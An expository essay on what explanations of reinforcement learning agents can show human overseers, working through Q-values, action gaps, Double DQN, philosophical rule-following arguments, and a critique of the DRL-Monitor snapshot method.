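# What explanations of a reinforcement learning agent's rules can and cannot establish for human overseers

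## Policies, action values and three meanings of "the agent's rule"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Researchers have applied the method to games and robots. The agents they train are often neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A trained network outputs an action for any situation it meets, but it contains no sentence or line of code that gives the reason for that action.

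This is awkward for the overseer, the person who must decide whether to trust, correct or stop the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that people find it hard to verify and predict what such agents do, and that this difficulty often hampers the agents' use outside the laboratory. A 2025 survey by Saulières, with the same title, reviews more than 250 papers from the research field that has grown up around this problem. One of the earlier papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (Dao, Mishra and Lee, 2018), proposed storing "snapshots", moments from training that a second model picks out as important. It claimed that the snapshots "explain learned rule of what action an agent takes in a given state". Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as a rule.

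### A maze with four squares

Dao and colleagues tried their method on a maze of eight by eight blocks. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 5 for bumping into a wall or obstacle. It gains 30 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. A smaller maze with the same rewards is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It has two rows of three squares, and the top row is A, B, C. D is below A, a solid block is below B, and the green goal is below C. The only way from D to the goal is up to A, right through B to C, then down.

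The state is the information available to the agent at a given moment, here a picture of the maze with a pink marker at the agent's position. The actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is the score for a single move. A policy is the agent's learned mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In this maze, a good policy is to go up at D, right at A and B, and down at C. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so later rewards count less.

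The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking it. The quantity under estimation, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, define it, is

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where s is the state, a the action, R₁, R₂ and so on the successive rewards, and E an average over whatever chance is involved. In the small maze one can work backwards from the goal. With γ at 0.9, stepping down from C is worth 30. Stepping right from B costs 1 and leads to C, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26. Here are the values that a perfectly trained agent would hold:

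| Agent stands on | Best action | Q-value | Next best action | Q-value | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | up | 19.16 | any bump | 12.24 | 6.92 |
| A | right | 22.40 | down | 16.24 | 6.16 |
| B | right | 26.00 | left | 19.16 | 6.84 |
| C | down | 30.00 | left | 22.40 | 7.60 |

The last column is the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action in a state and the next best. The larger the gap, the more estimation error it takes to change which action looks best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger of a small gap with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating cake gives an immediate reward but carries a 50% chance of landing in a permanently bad state. In the example, abstaining is better by only a tiny amount ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can produce the worst possible policy, eating cake every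 time.

Gaps also depend on the discount factor γ. With γ raised to 0.99, the figure that Dao and colleagues used, the gap at B falls from 6.84 to about 2.56, because delaying the prize by one wasted move now reduces its value very little. Removing the block from the maze reduces the gap at A to zero, since going right and going down are then equally short. An overseer who asks why the agent went right at A rather than down may then be asking about a choice decided only by a rounding error.

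The value of an action that the agent did not take is easy to misread. The 19.16 for going left at B is the value of going left once and acting well from then on. Always going left would instead take the agent to A, where it would bump into the wall forever, for a total of −46. Bellemare and colleagues make the same point about the cake, where the standard value describes an agent that eats once and then abstains.

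### How a deep Q-network learns the values

Nobody can write out such a table for a video game, where almost every screen is new. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number, the Q-value, for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Tested on seven Atari games, the method outperformed all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

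After each move, the algorithm saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state as one record in a replay buffer, which in the Atari work held the most recent million frames. It then draws a small random batch of records and trains the network on them. Suppose one record is "at B, went right, reward −1, arrived at C", and the half-trained network's estimates are 10 for going right at B and 20 for the best action at C. The algorithm uses the record to calculate a better estimate for going right at B, −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and adjusts the parameters to move the network's output from 10 towards 17. Repeated updates like this spread the value of the goal backwards through the maze, one step at a time. In the later version of DQN that van Hasselt and colleagues describe, the estimate for C comes from a target network, a periodic copy of the main network that stays fixed between copies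 so that the training targets don't shift with every update.

The agent trains on randomly drawn records because consecutive moments of a game resemble each other. Mnih and colleagues explain that training on them in order is inefficient and can trap the agent in a loop. If the current best action is to go left, for example, the new data come mostly from the left-hand side. Mixing old and new records reduces this effect, but it also means that the buffer does not accurately represent how the finished agent behaves. Earlier versions of the network chose many of the stored actions, and others were random, because the agent explores during training by acting at random, on every move at first and later on one move in ten.

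Q-values tend to be too high. Suppose all four actions in a state are truly worth 20, and the network estimates them at 21, 19, 20.5 and 19.5. The estimates are right on average, but the training target uses the highest, 21, which passes an error of +1 back to earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that this happens whatever the source of the errors. If m actions are equally good, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), or about 0.46 in this example. They also compared DQN's estimates on Atari games with the discounted rewards the trained agents actually collected. The estimates were consistently too high, and in some games they were vastly too high.

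Their remedy, Double DQN, splits the job in two. The current network picks the action that looks best in the next state, and the target network supplies that action's value:

target = r + γ Q_target(s′, argmax Q_current(s′, a)),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, and "argmax" means the action with the highest value. In the example the current network still picks the first action, but if the target network happens to put that action at 19.8, the figure passed back is 19.8 and not 21. The cure is partial. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the target network is only a delayed copy of the first, so the two tend to share their errors. Their own method trains two sets of values against each other, and it overestimates less and beats Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

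Dao and colleagues used their snapshots to explain a Double DQN agent. The model that selects the snapshots learns to predict the agent's Q-values, which are estimates with a known bias. The agent's action depends only on the order of those values, so, as van Hasselt and colleagues note, an error that raised every value by the same amount would not change the policy.

*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the Atari researchers used the same architecture and training procedure on every game, but a network trained for one game could not play another well. Because the networks differed in this way, a question about "the agent's rule" concerns one trained network, not the architecture and training procedure that produced it.

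### Behaviour, summary, mechanism

An agent's rule can mean its behaviour, which is the action it takes in each state, regardless of how or why. For the small maze, this rule is a list of four entries. For a network that takes in colour pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, the format Dao and colleagues used, the list is just as definite but too long to print. Each picture consists of 19,200 numbers, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has more than 46,000 digits.

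The rule as summary is a short statement that reproduces the agent's actions over a stated set of states. "Take the shortest way to the green square" is one example, and "From the bottom left go up; along the top go right; at the right-hand end go down" is another. Both are accurate for the four squares. Sometimes the summary is a surrogate, a readable model that researchers train to imitate the agent. They then report its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the agent's on those states. Milani and colleagues warn that this explains the approximation and not the original policy.

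The rule as mechanism is the set of features and internal steps that produce the action. Two networks trained in the small maze, with the goal always in the same place, could have different mechanisms. The first might locate the green square in the picture and work out the first step of a route to it. The second might use only the position of the pink marker, having in effect memorised an action for each position.

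| Picture | Goal-finding network | Place-memorising network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at D, green square bottom right | up | up |
| Agent at A, green square bottom right | right | right |
| Agent at B, green square bottom right | right | right |
| Agent at C, green square bottom right | down | down |
| Agent at B, green square moved to bottom left | left | right |

On the first four pictures, the two networks share a policy and receive the same rewards, and nothing in training favours one over the other. More runs in the same maze would not distinguish them. Both summaries have perfect fidelity to both networks. An overseer could therefore be told that the place-memorising network follows the rule "take the shortest way to the green square" and find no fault in that explanation until somebody moved the goal.

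A network could find its route by searching outwards from the green square or from the agent, and choose the same action either way in every possible picture. The rule as behaviour would then be the same even though the rule as mechanism differed. An overseer who cares only about actions can ignore that difference, but it would matter to someone who wanted to repair or alter the network.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

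Philosophers discussed this problem before engineers did, in a dispute about grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two systems of English grammar that define exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine calls fitting "a matter of true description" and guiding "a matter of cause and effect".

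A summary with perfect fidelity fits the agent's behaviour. The rule as mechanism causes that behaviour, but does not guide it in Quine's sense, because he counted behaviour as guided by a rule only if the one behaving knows the rule and can state it. No maze network meets that standard. Overseers want something closer to the view Quine was attacking. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers unconsciously use one particular grammar out of several equivalent ones. Quine did not call this impossible, but he asked what observable difference would show it, since the rival grammars agree on every sentence. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to accept. He thought asking the speakers would not help, because the linguist has no test for the question they would be asked. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that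 Chomsky answered these arguments, but disagrees with it. Either way, it is fair to demand a test from anybody who claims to have found an agent's rule.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) takes a related worry further. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she had done before fits quus as well as plus. Including the answers she would be disposed to give does not help, because those are also finite, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only beyond them.

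The place-memorising network is an everyday analogue of quus. It agrees with the goal-finding network on all past cases but differs on a new one, and no list of past cases, however long, rules out every such rival. This part of the argument applies fully to machines, including to their stored training experiences, which are a finite list of cases.

The rest applies poorly to trained networks. Kripke's sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's mind and past, and still denies that any fact there settles what she meant or which answer she ought to give now. An overseer has a smaller question, and need not decide whether the network that goes right at B, with the goal behind it, is making a mistake by its own standards. The overseer can call it a mistake by the designer's standards and ask what produced it. The parameters already fix the network's output for every possible picture, so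 anyone can find its answer to the fifth picture by drawing it and feeding it in. Researchers can also record the network's internal activity, overwrite part of it and run the same picture again. This gives them the sort of test that Quine demanded, even for mechanisms that produce the same action in every case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the answers Kripke rejects include the idea that a machine could embody the addition function and the idea that plus is simply the simpler hypothesis. Berger (2012) explains that he rejects the first because a physical machine can break down, and calling an output a breakdown already assumes which function the machine was computing. An overseer who opens the network can see which numbers produce the action. But a person's description of those numbers, such as "this part detects the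 green square", still rests on finitely many trials, and a part that responds to green squares in every picture tried may respond to something else in the next. Experiments can rule out rival descriptions one at a time, but even if the remaining description is also the simplest, that doesn't prove the network works that way.

### Changing something, and what an overseer may ask

An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what changes as a result. Moving the green square while leaving the agent at B is an intervention, whereas watching the agent for another week is only observation. A confounder is a third factor that influences two variables and so makes them move together even when neither affects the other. Suppose the maze picture also shows a time bar that shrinks with each step. On the usual run from D to the goal, the bar is full when the agent goes up and nearly empty when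 it goes down, so the bar and the action are perfectly correlated. This could happen even if the network ignores the bar, because progress along the route is a confounder that determines both how much time is left and which way the agent must turn. An overseer can test whether the bar matters by repainting it while leaving the agent where it stands. If the action stays the same at every square and for every length of bar, the bar was not affecting it. Milani and colleagues caution that people may mistake a correlational explanation for a causal one.

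In these terms, a causal account is a statement of which variables the action depends on, supported by evidence of what happens when someone changes them. An overseer who only wants to know what the agent will do in its current state needs no explanation. They can run the network and find the action with the highest Q-value. The action gap is a rough sign of how easily that choice could change.

It is harder to predict what the agent will do in other states, because there may be too many to try. One method that Saulières describes builds a graph of the agent's behaviour and uses it to answer questions such as what the agent will do in a given region of states, or when it performs a given action. Such a summary is useful within its stated set of states. Outside that set, its accuracy depends on whether it happens to match the mechanism, as the example of the moved goal showed.

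Why an agent acted as it did is a question about mechanism, and people usually ask it with an alternative in mind, such as why the agent went right instead of left. Q-values of 26 for right and 19.16 for left explain the choice in one sense, because they show that the network assigns a higher value to going right. They don't show what in the image caused it to do so.

The overseer may also ask what would change the action. Saulières defines a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies which part of the input must change for the agent to act differently, and he notes that such methods are under-represented in the field. Moving the green square is enough to change the goal-finding network's action at B. No change to the goal will change the place-memorising network's action, so an overseer who wants it to turn left at B must retrain it or alter its parameters.

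## How snapshots are chosen and weighted

In DRL-Monitor, the system Dao and colleagues proposed, the Double DQN agent learns the game as usual. A second model, the monitor, predicts the agent's Q-values from the snapshots and never chooses an action. The monitor's mathematics predates deep Q-networks. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) presented it as a general way to make predictions that depend on only a few examples.

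### Measuring how alike two moments are

The agent's network passes each picture through several layers before it outputs Q-values. The monitor compares pictures using the activity of the last layer before the output, a list of numbers that Dao and colleagues call the perception, instead of the raw pixels. It therefore counts two moments as alike when this network responds to them alike. In the place-memorising network from the small maze, moving the green square might barely change the perception, so the monitor would treat the two pictures as almost the same moment.

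The monitor pairs each perception with the action taken, which it writes as a point on a plane: left is [−1, 0], right is [1, 0], up is [0, 1] and down is [0, −1]. It then compares the pair with a stored example by multiplying two similarity functions, or kernels:

k(x, xᵢ) = kₛ(p, pᵢ) × kₐ(a, aᵢ),

where x is the moment with perception p and action a, and xᵢ is the example with perception pᵢ and action aᵢ. Each kernel has the form exp(−g·d²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and g controls how quickly similarity fades. The result is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Dao (2022), in *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, set g to 0.35 for perceptions and 1 for actions in one group of experiments.

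With those settings, the similarity between going right and going up is 0.135, and the similarity between going right and going left is 0.018. Multiplying the kernels means both the picture and the action have to match, so an example of the agent going left at B contributes almost nothing to the estimate for going right at B, even though the picture is identical.

### Fitting Q-values with few examples

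Suppose the monitor has N moments from recent training, the agent's Q-value for each, and M examples to predict them from. The model is

Q = Φw + ε.

Here Q is the list of N Q-values, and Φ is a table of similarities with a row for each moment and a column for each example. The list w holds one weight per example, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The monitor predicts a Q-value by multiplying each example's weight by its similarity to the moment and adding up the results.

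Every moment in the batch is a candidate example, so there can be as many weights as Q-values, and an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly by using all of them. Sparse Bayesian learning discourages this by assuming in advance that each weight wᵢ is probably near zero. The assumption takes the form of a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/αᵢ, and each weight has its own α. A large α holds the weight close to zero, and an infinite α fixes it there, which deletes the example from the model. Given the α values, the fitted weights have the following covariance Σ and mean μ:

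Σ = (A + σ⁻²ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and μ = σ⁻²ΣΦᵀQ,

where A is a square table with α₁, α₂ and so on down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of μ are the snapshot weights, and the diagonal of Σ gives the uncertainty about each one.

The remaining task is to choose the α values. The algorithm looks for those that make the observed Q-values most probable after averaging over all the weights the assumption allows. This quantity, the marginal likelihood, is a bell curve in N dimensions with mean zero and covariance

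C = σ²I + ΦA⁻¹Φᵀ,

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal. Adding an example widens the range of Q-values the model could have produced, so each particular set of Q-values becomes less probable unless the example helps to explain the data. Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, separated these two effects for a single example i. Write φᵢ for its column in Φ, and C₋ᵢ for C with the contribution of example i taken out. Then

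sᵢ = φᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹φᵢ and qᵢ = φᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹Q.

The sparsity factor s measures the cost of widening the model. The quality factor q measures how well the example accounts for Q-values that the others leave unexplained. The part of the logarithm of the marginal likelihood that depends on αᵢ is

½[log αᵢ − log(αᵢ + sᵢ) + qᵢ²/(αᵢ + sᵢ)].

Faul and Tipping proved that this expression has a single maximum. If qᵢ² is greater than sᵢ, the maximum lies at αᵢ = sᵢ²/(qᵢ² − sᵢ), and the algorithm adds the example or, if it is already in the model, updates its α. Otherwise the best α is infinite, and the algorithm deletes the example or leaves it out.

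In a simple example of the test, moments X and Y have a similarity of 0.9 and Q-values of 26 and 24, and the noise variance is 1. With nothing else in the model, X has s = 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 and q = 26 + 0.9 × 24 = 47.6. Its q² is about 2,266, far above s, so it enters. Once X is in the model, Y has an s of about 0.021 and a q² of only about 0.010, so it fails. If Y had been tested before X was added, its q² would have been about 2,247 and its s 1.81, and it would have passed. The algorithm leaves Y out because X already predicts a value of about 0.9 × 26 = 23.4 for it, close to its actual 24. A moment may therefore be left out of the snapshots even if it was as important to the agent as one that was included.

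The test q² > s is also easy to pass. If an example added nothing and the model's other assumptions held, q would be a random number with mean 0 and variance s. An example passes when q is more than one standard deviation from zero, so a useless one would pass a single test about 32% of the time.

After each change the algorithm recalculates μ and Σ and estimates the noise again:

σ² = ‖Q − Q̂‖² / (N − M + Σₘ αₘΣₘₘ),

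where Q̂ is the list of predictions and M now counts only the examples still in the model. This is the squared prediction error divided by the number of moments, less a correction for the weights that the data have determined. The cycle repeats until it settles. Tipping and Faul (2003), in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models*, built their quick version of the method on this one-by-one addition and deletion, and DRL-Monitor uses it. Faul and Tipping showed that updating α in this way never lowers the marginal likelihood, but also that the final maximum need not be the only one. In the version that Dao's background chapter describes, the algorithm starts from a single random example, so two runs on the same data could end with different snapshots.

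The DRL-Monitor papers contain several misprints in these formulas. Dao and colleagues define A as αI, which looks like one α shared by all examples, but then the algorithm could not delete one example and keep another. They also write the marginal likelihood as if the weights were already known and give it a mean of Φμ, although they describe it as zero-mean. Dao's background chapter has the correct A but inverts two terms of C₋ᵢ, which should read σ²I + Σⱼ αⱼ⁻¹φⱼφⱼᵀ, with the sum running over every example except i. The 2018 paper prints the test and the update for α correctly, so the errors are probably in the writing and not in the program.

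### One prediction by hand

Suppose the monitor has kept three snapshots from the small maze: going right at A, going down at C and going left at B. The agent's Q-values for them are 22.40, 30.00 and 19.16. Suppose also that the squared distance between perceptions is 0.5 for neighbouring squares and 2 between A and C. With noise and the pull towards zero ignored, the weights that reproduce the three Q-values exactly are about 20.4, 26.8 and 15.8. The monitor can then estimate the value of going right at B, which is not among the snapshots:

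| Snapshot | Weight | Similarity of perception | Similarity of action | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 20.4 | 0.839 | 1 | 0.839 | 17.1 |
| Down at C | 26.8 | 0.839 | 0.135 | 0.114 | 3.0 |
| Left at B | 15.8 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to about 20.5, while the agent's Q-value is 26. The estimate is too low because the model has no constant term, so any moment that resembles none of the snapshots gets a predicted value near zero. For going up at B, an action that none of the three snapshots shows, the estimate is 4.9 and the agent's value is 18.4.

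Dao and colleagues present snapshots in two ways. To explain a single moment, they show the three stored snapshots most similar to it, each with its weight. To describe a stage of training, they show the three with the largest weights, ignoring the sign. In the table, "right at A" would come first by similarity and "down at C" by weight, so an overseer needs to know which ranking they are seeing.

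### What goes into storage, and with what weight

The monitor fits its model again and again as the agent trains, each time on new moments together with the snapshots already in storage. Each fit has to pass a quality filter before its examples can enter the storage:

√Σ(Q̂ᵢ − Qᵢ)² < τ × √Σ(Q̄ − Qᵢ)².

The left side is the monitor's error. The right side is the error it would make by predicting the average Q-value, Q̄, every time, multiplied by a number τ between 0 and 1. Dao and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for the maze and 0.1 for the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. For four moments with Q-values of 20, 24, 26 and 30, predicting the average gives an error of 7.21, so the monitor's error must be below 3.61 in the maze setting and below 0.72 in the Atari setting. A monitor that misses every value by 1 has an error of 2, which passes in the maze setting but fails in the Atari setting. If a fit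 fails, none of its examples enter the storage.

*Evidence-based Debugging with DRL-Monitor* (Dao and Lee, 2019) prints the filter without the square roots, which makes it more lenient at the same τ. With τ at 0.1, the monitor that misses each value by 1 now passes, because its squared error of 4 is below the limit of 5.2. A value of τ therefore means little without its formula.

The storage keeps a snapshot's picture, its action, and the mean and variance of its weight. When a fit selects a snapshot that is already there, the monitor updates the weight by

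new stored weight = (1 − c) × old stored weight + c × weight in the newest fit,

where c is a number between 0 and 1. When a fit selects an example whose similarity to a stored snapshot exceeds 0.99, the monitor does not store a second picture. It multiplies the new example's weight by the similarity and uses the result to update the snapshot that is already there. Two new examples with weights of 8 and 3, and similarities of 0.995 and 0.992 to the same stored snapshot, would together supply a weight of about 10.9. The storage would still show the old picture, even though the newest fit selected two others.

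Dao and colleagues set c to 1 in their experiments, so the newest fit replaces the old weight. Their paper gives no rule for a stored snapshot that the newest fit does not select. If its weight stays as it was, the storage mixes weights from different fits, which were never meant to be added together. Suppose an early fit keeps X from the earlier example with a weight of 26, a later fit keeps Y with a weight of 24, and X and Y are not similar enough to merge. Together they predict 26 + 0.9 × 24 = 47.6 for X, nearly twice the agent's value, though each fit could have passed the filter on its own.

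The agent's network also changes between fits. The storage holds pictures, not the network's representations of them, so the monitor has to pass an old picture through the current network to compare it with anything. The monitor may then multiply a weight left over from an early fit by a similarity computed with a later version of the network than the one used to calculate the weight.

Many weights do seem to fall to zero. By the end of training on Pong, the storage held 764 snapshots, but only 221 were "active", meaning their weights were not close to zero. For Ms. Pac-Man, the figures were 993 and 236. An overseer who wants to use the weights should still check which fit each weight came from.

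### From Lee's agent to later monitors

The method began as a way to build an agent. In *Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2017), the sparse Bayesian model was itself the agent's Q-function, so there was no neural network to monitor. To stop agents forgetting old lessons as they learned new ones, Lee carried the selected examples from each batch of training into the next, and called this collection snapshot memory. One test was the mountain car, a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Over ten runs, Lee's agent needed a median of 10.5 stored examples, while a competing method needed 128.5.

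Lee's agent calculated its Q-values from stored examples, so changing an example's weight could change the agent's next action. Dao and colleagues kept the mathematics but moved it outside the agent, so deleting all of DRL-Monitor's stored snapshots would not change how the Double DQN agent acts.

Lee's version differed from the later one in several details. Lee's filter compared the monitor's average error with a fixed number, whereas the later filter compares it with the spread of the Q-values. Lee also set the weights of discarded examples to zero, which would prevent the double counting of X and Y. He varied c between tasks, using 1 for the mountain car and 0.1 for balancing a pole on a cart.

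Dao and Lee then presented the snapshots as "evidence" for debugging. They argued that a programmer could use them to spot bad behaviour during training, such as a Ms. Pac-Man agent continuing towards food when a ghost was in the way. Dao's thesis collects this work and adds three uses.

In one of them, the monitor tags moments in the replay buffer, and the agent draws half of every training batch from the tagged ones. Across 11 Atari games, this raised scores, measured relative to a human player's, by an average of 47% over ordinary replay. Most of the results come from a single training run per game and a buffer of only 10,000 records, though Dao repeated the comparison five times on two of the games and found a similar advantage. This is decent evidence that the tagged moments are useful to learn from, but it doesn't show that they explain why the finished agent acts as it does.

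In another chapter, Dao tries to reduce the number of snapshots, since few people would look through 764 pictures. The new module predicts the value of a situation regardless of the action, so moments that differ only in the action no longer need separate examples. It also masks each picture, keeping only the areas that most affect the probability of the action the agent chose. A threshold sets how much the mask hides. Dao also calls this threshold τ, but it is unrelated to the quality filter.

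| Mask threshold | Snapshots in Breakout | Snapshots in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mask) | 414 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 152 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 128 | 82 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 124 | 78 |

Most of the reduction comes from applying any mask, and raising the threshold has no steady effect. The thesis compares the Pong figures with the earlier 764, but the comparison is loose because the module used a different kernel and the new agent learned by a different method, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In Breakout the monitor's error also rose, from 1.30 at a threshold of 0.2 to 1.82 at 0.8. Another drawback of the shorter list is that the fit no longer includes the action, so the snapshots can be used to estimate how good a situation is but not to compare going left with going right.

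The last use is continual learning, in which an agent faces a series of tasks and tends to forget the old ones. Here the storage also keeps each snapshot's perception, and training penalises the network if its response to an old snapshot drifts. The collections were again large. In a game about catching falling fruit, the monitor kept 755 to 1,363 snapshots per task out of 25,000 moments, which is few enough to train on but too many for an overseer to read.

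### A corpus of past decisions

Explanations by example can also work without fitting Q-values. A corpus-based explanation searches a collection of past decisions for the ones most similar to each new decision. The replay buffer could serve as the corpus. For the agent at B, an overseer would see the stored moments when the agent's perceptions were most similar to its current ones, what it did in each, and what happened next. A more elaborate version describes the new moment as a mixture of past cases, for example 70% one and 30% another.

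Snapshot weights are regression coefficients, unlike the shares in such a mixture, which measure resemblance and add up to 100%. The weights depend on the scale of the Q-values, can be negative, and have no fixed total, so a weight of 20 cannot be read as 20%.

Retrieval keeps near-duplicates, so an overseer may have to look at ten almost identical pictures, but can at least see that the situation was common. DRL-Monitor drops duplicates, so the overseer can't tell from its snapshots how often something happened. It can also drop a rare accident if the other snapshots already predict its Q-value well, whereas with retrieval the accident would still be in the corpus, where an overseer could search for it.

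## Whether snapshots state the rule the agent follows

After their maze experiment, Dao and colleagues write that the snapshots "explain learned rule of what action an agent takes in a given state". Dao's thesis repeats the claim almost word for word. Neither text spells out the reasoning, but the experiments around it suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The monitor reproduces the agent's Q-values.
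2. The snapshots it keeps are the experiences that matter.
3. The snapshots nearest to a given moment show the action the agent takes there.
4. The snapshots therefore state the rule that the agent follows.

### What the maze and Pong showed

During training, the maze agent always started in the top left corner. When Dao and colleagues started the trained agent there again, it took the best path to the goal. For each junction on the way, they displayed the three nearest snapshots, which they say captured the right decision. They then started the agent from a place where it had little experience, and it took a longer path than necessary. They again displayed the nearest snapshots, which they say show when the agent decided wrongly and what it did.

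The second run is more informative because the first is fully consistent with the rule "take the shortest way to the green square". An overseer who inferred that rule from the first set of snapshots would have predicted the wrong path from the new start. The snapshots also don't show that a decision was wrong. A reader can tell only because the whole maze is visible and the squares are easy to count.

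Dao and colleagues also suggest that an agent might choose a longer path to avoid a "dangerous zone". Dao's thesis adds that a moment close to a snapshot with a low Q-value is dangerous. But the worst danger in this maze is a 5-point penalty for bumping into something, and the same snapshots would fit a detour caused by lack of practice just as well.

In Pong, the agent moves a bar up and down to return a ball. Dao and colleagues displayed the three snapshots with the largest weights at each of three stages of training, drawn from a store that grew to 764. After 300,000 iterations, these snapshots showed moments that led directly to a lost point. At 1.5 million, they showed the agent catching the ball, but only when it was close. By 1.9 million, they included moves made while the ball was still far away.

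For the trained agent, the paper shows the active snapshots most similar to the current screen. At one point in a rally, all three showed nearly the same thing, the ball hitting the edge of the agent's bar and leaving on a path that beats the opponent. The agent repeatedly wins points this way. "Hit the ball with the edge of the bar" is a reasonable guess at a rule, and one an overseer might well have missed without the snapshots. But a person has to put that rule into words, and the paper doesn't test it, for instance by serving the ball from unusual positions.

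### How good the monitor's copy has to be

The evidence for the first premise is the quality filter. Squaring both sides of its inequality turns it into a statement about R², the share of the variation in the Q-values that the monitor's predictions account for:

R² > 1 − τ².

The maze setting, τ = 0.5, therefore guarantees an R² above 0.75, and the Atari setting, τ = 0.1, one above 0.99. If the filter has no square roots, as Dao and Lee print it, the guarantees drop to 0.5 and 0.9. A particular fit may be much better than the minimum. But the guarantee applies only to the moments used to fit the monitor, not to its predictions for new ones.

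An R² of 0.75 sounds respectable, but it may be too low to tell which action the agent prefers. Suppose the agent's Q-values are exact, the last move earns 30 and every earlier move costs 1. With γ at 0.99, the value of the best move from a square d steps from the goal is

130 × 0.99^(d−1) − 100.

When the agent is five steps away, the correct move has a value of 24.9. A step in the wrong direction gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent six steps away, so its value is −1 + 0.99 × 23.6 = 22.4. The action gap is about 2.5.

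The filter's limit depends on how much the Q-values vary across the batch. In an eight-by-eight maze whose obstacles don't lengthen the route, going from one corner to the opposite one takes 14 moves, and the Q-values rise from 14.1 to 30 along the way. If each of those moves appears equally often in the batch, the standard deviation of their Q-values is 4.94. The filter then accepts a typical (root-mean-square) error of up to half that, 2.47, which is almost exactly the action gap. If the batch instead contains one best move from every square of an open maze, the limit is 1.93.

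Suppose a monitor barely passes, and its errors on the two actions are independent and follow a bell curve. Five steps from the goal, it would rank the wrong move above the right one about 24% of the time. If τ were 0.1, the typical error could be at most 0.49, and the monitor would almost never make this mistake.

The stricter setting may still be too loose for Atari, where action gaps can be tiny. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that a Double DQN agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had an average action gap of roughly 0.04 and an average state value of about 15. The filter would keep the typical error below 0.04 there only if the standard deviation of the Q-values in the batch were under 0.4. Pong's gaps may be larger, but an R² of 0.99 alone isn't enough to establish that the monitor orders the actions as the agent does. Bellemare and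 colleagues concluded from their experiments that the action gap plays a central role in how well an agent performs when its values are approximate, as the monitor's are.

The first premise has a more basic problem. The monitor learns from the Q-value of the action the agent took, and a well-trained agent mostly takes the best one. On the 14-move route, a monitor that ignored the actions and used only the distance to the goal would achieve an R² of 1, even though it could not identify which way to go.

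DRL-Monitor takes the action into account, but its estimates shrink towards zero for actions that its snapshots don't show. In the maze, where most values are positive, this favours the recorded action. In Pong, where values can be negative, it can favour an unrecorded one. Suppose the agent is about to lose a point, and its Q-values are −0.80 for up and −0.95 for down. If the only relevant snapshot shows it going up, the monitor can correctly predict −0.80 for up. But with the kernel settings from Dao's thesis, its estimate for down is −0.80 × 0.018, or about −0.01, so it wrongly ranks down well above up even though its error on the recorded action is zero.

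### Which experiences matter, and which ones the overseer sees

The second premise is ambiguous because an experience can matter to the monitor's prediction or to the agent's training. The selection procedure tests only whether it matters to the prediction, but surveys have described the method in terms of training. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Lee's original sparse Bayesian method as giving an intuitive explanation of how past samples affect learning. Saulières lists the 2018 paper among works that identify the states that most affect training.

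Measuring that impact would require removing an experience and seeing what changes, which DRL-Monitor does not do. Saulières describes a method by Gottesman and colleagues (2020) that does this for agents trained on a fixed dataset. It compares the values learned from all the data with the values learned without one transition, and counts the transition as influential if the two sets of values differ a lot.

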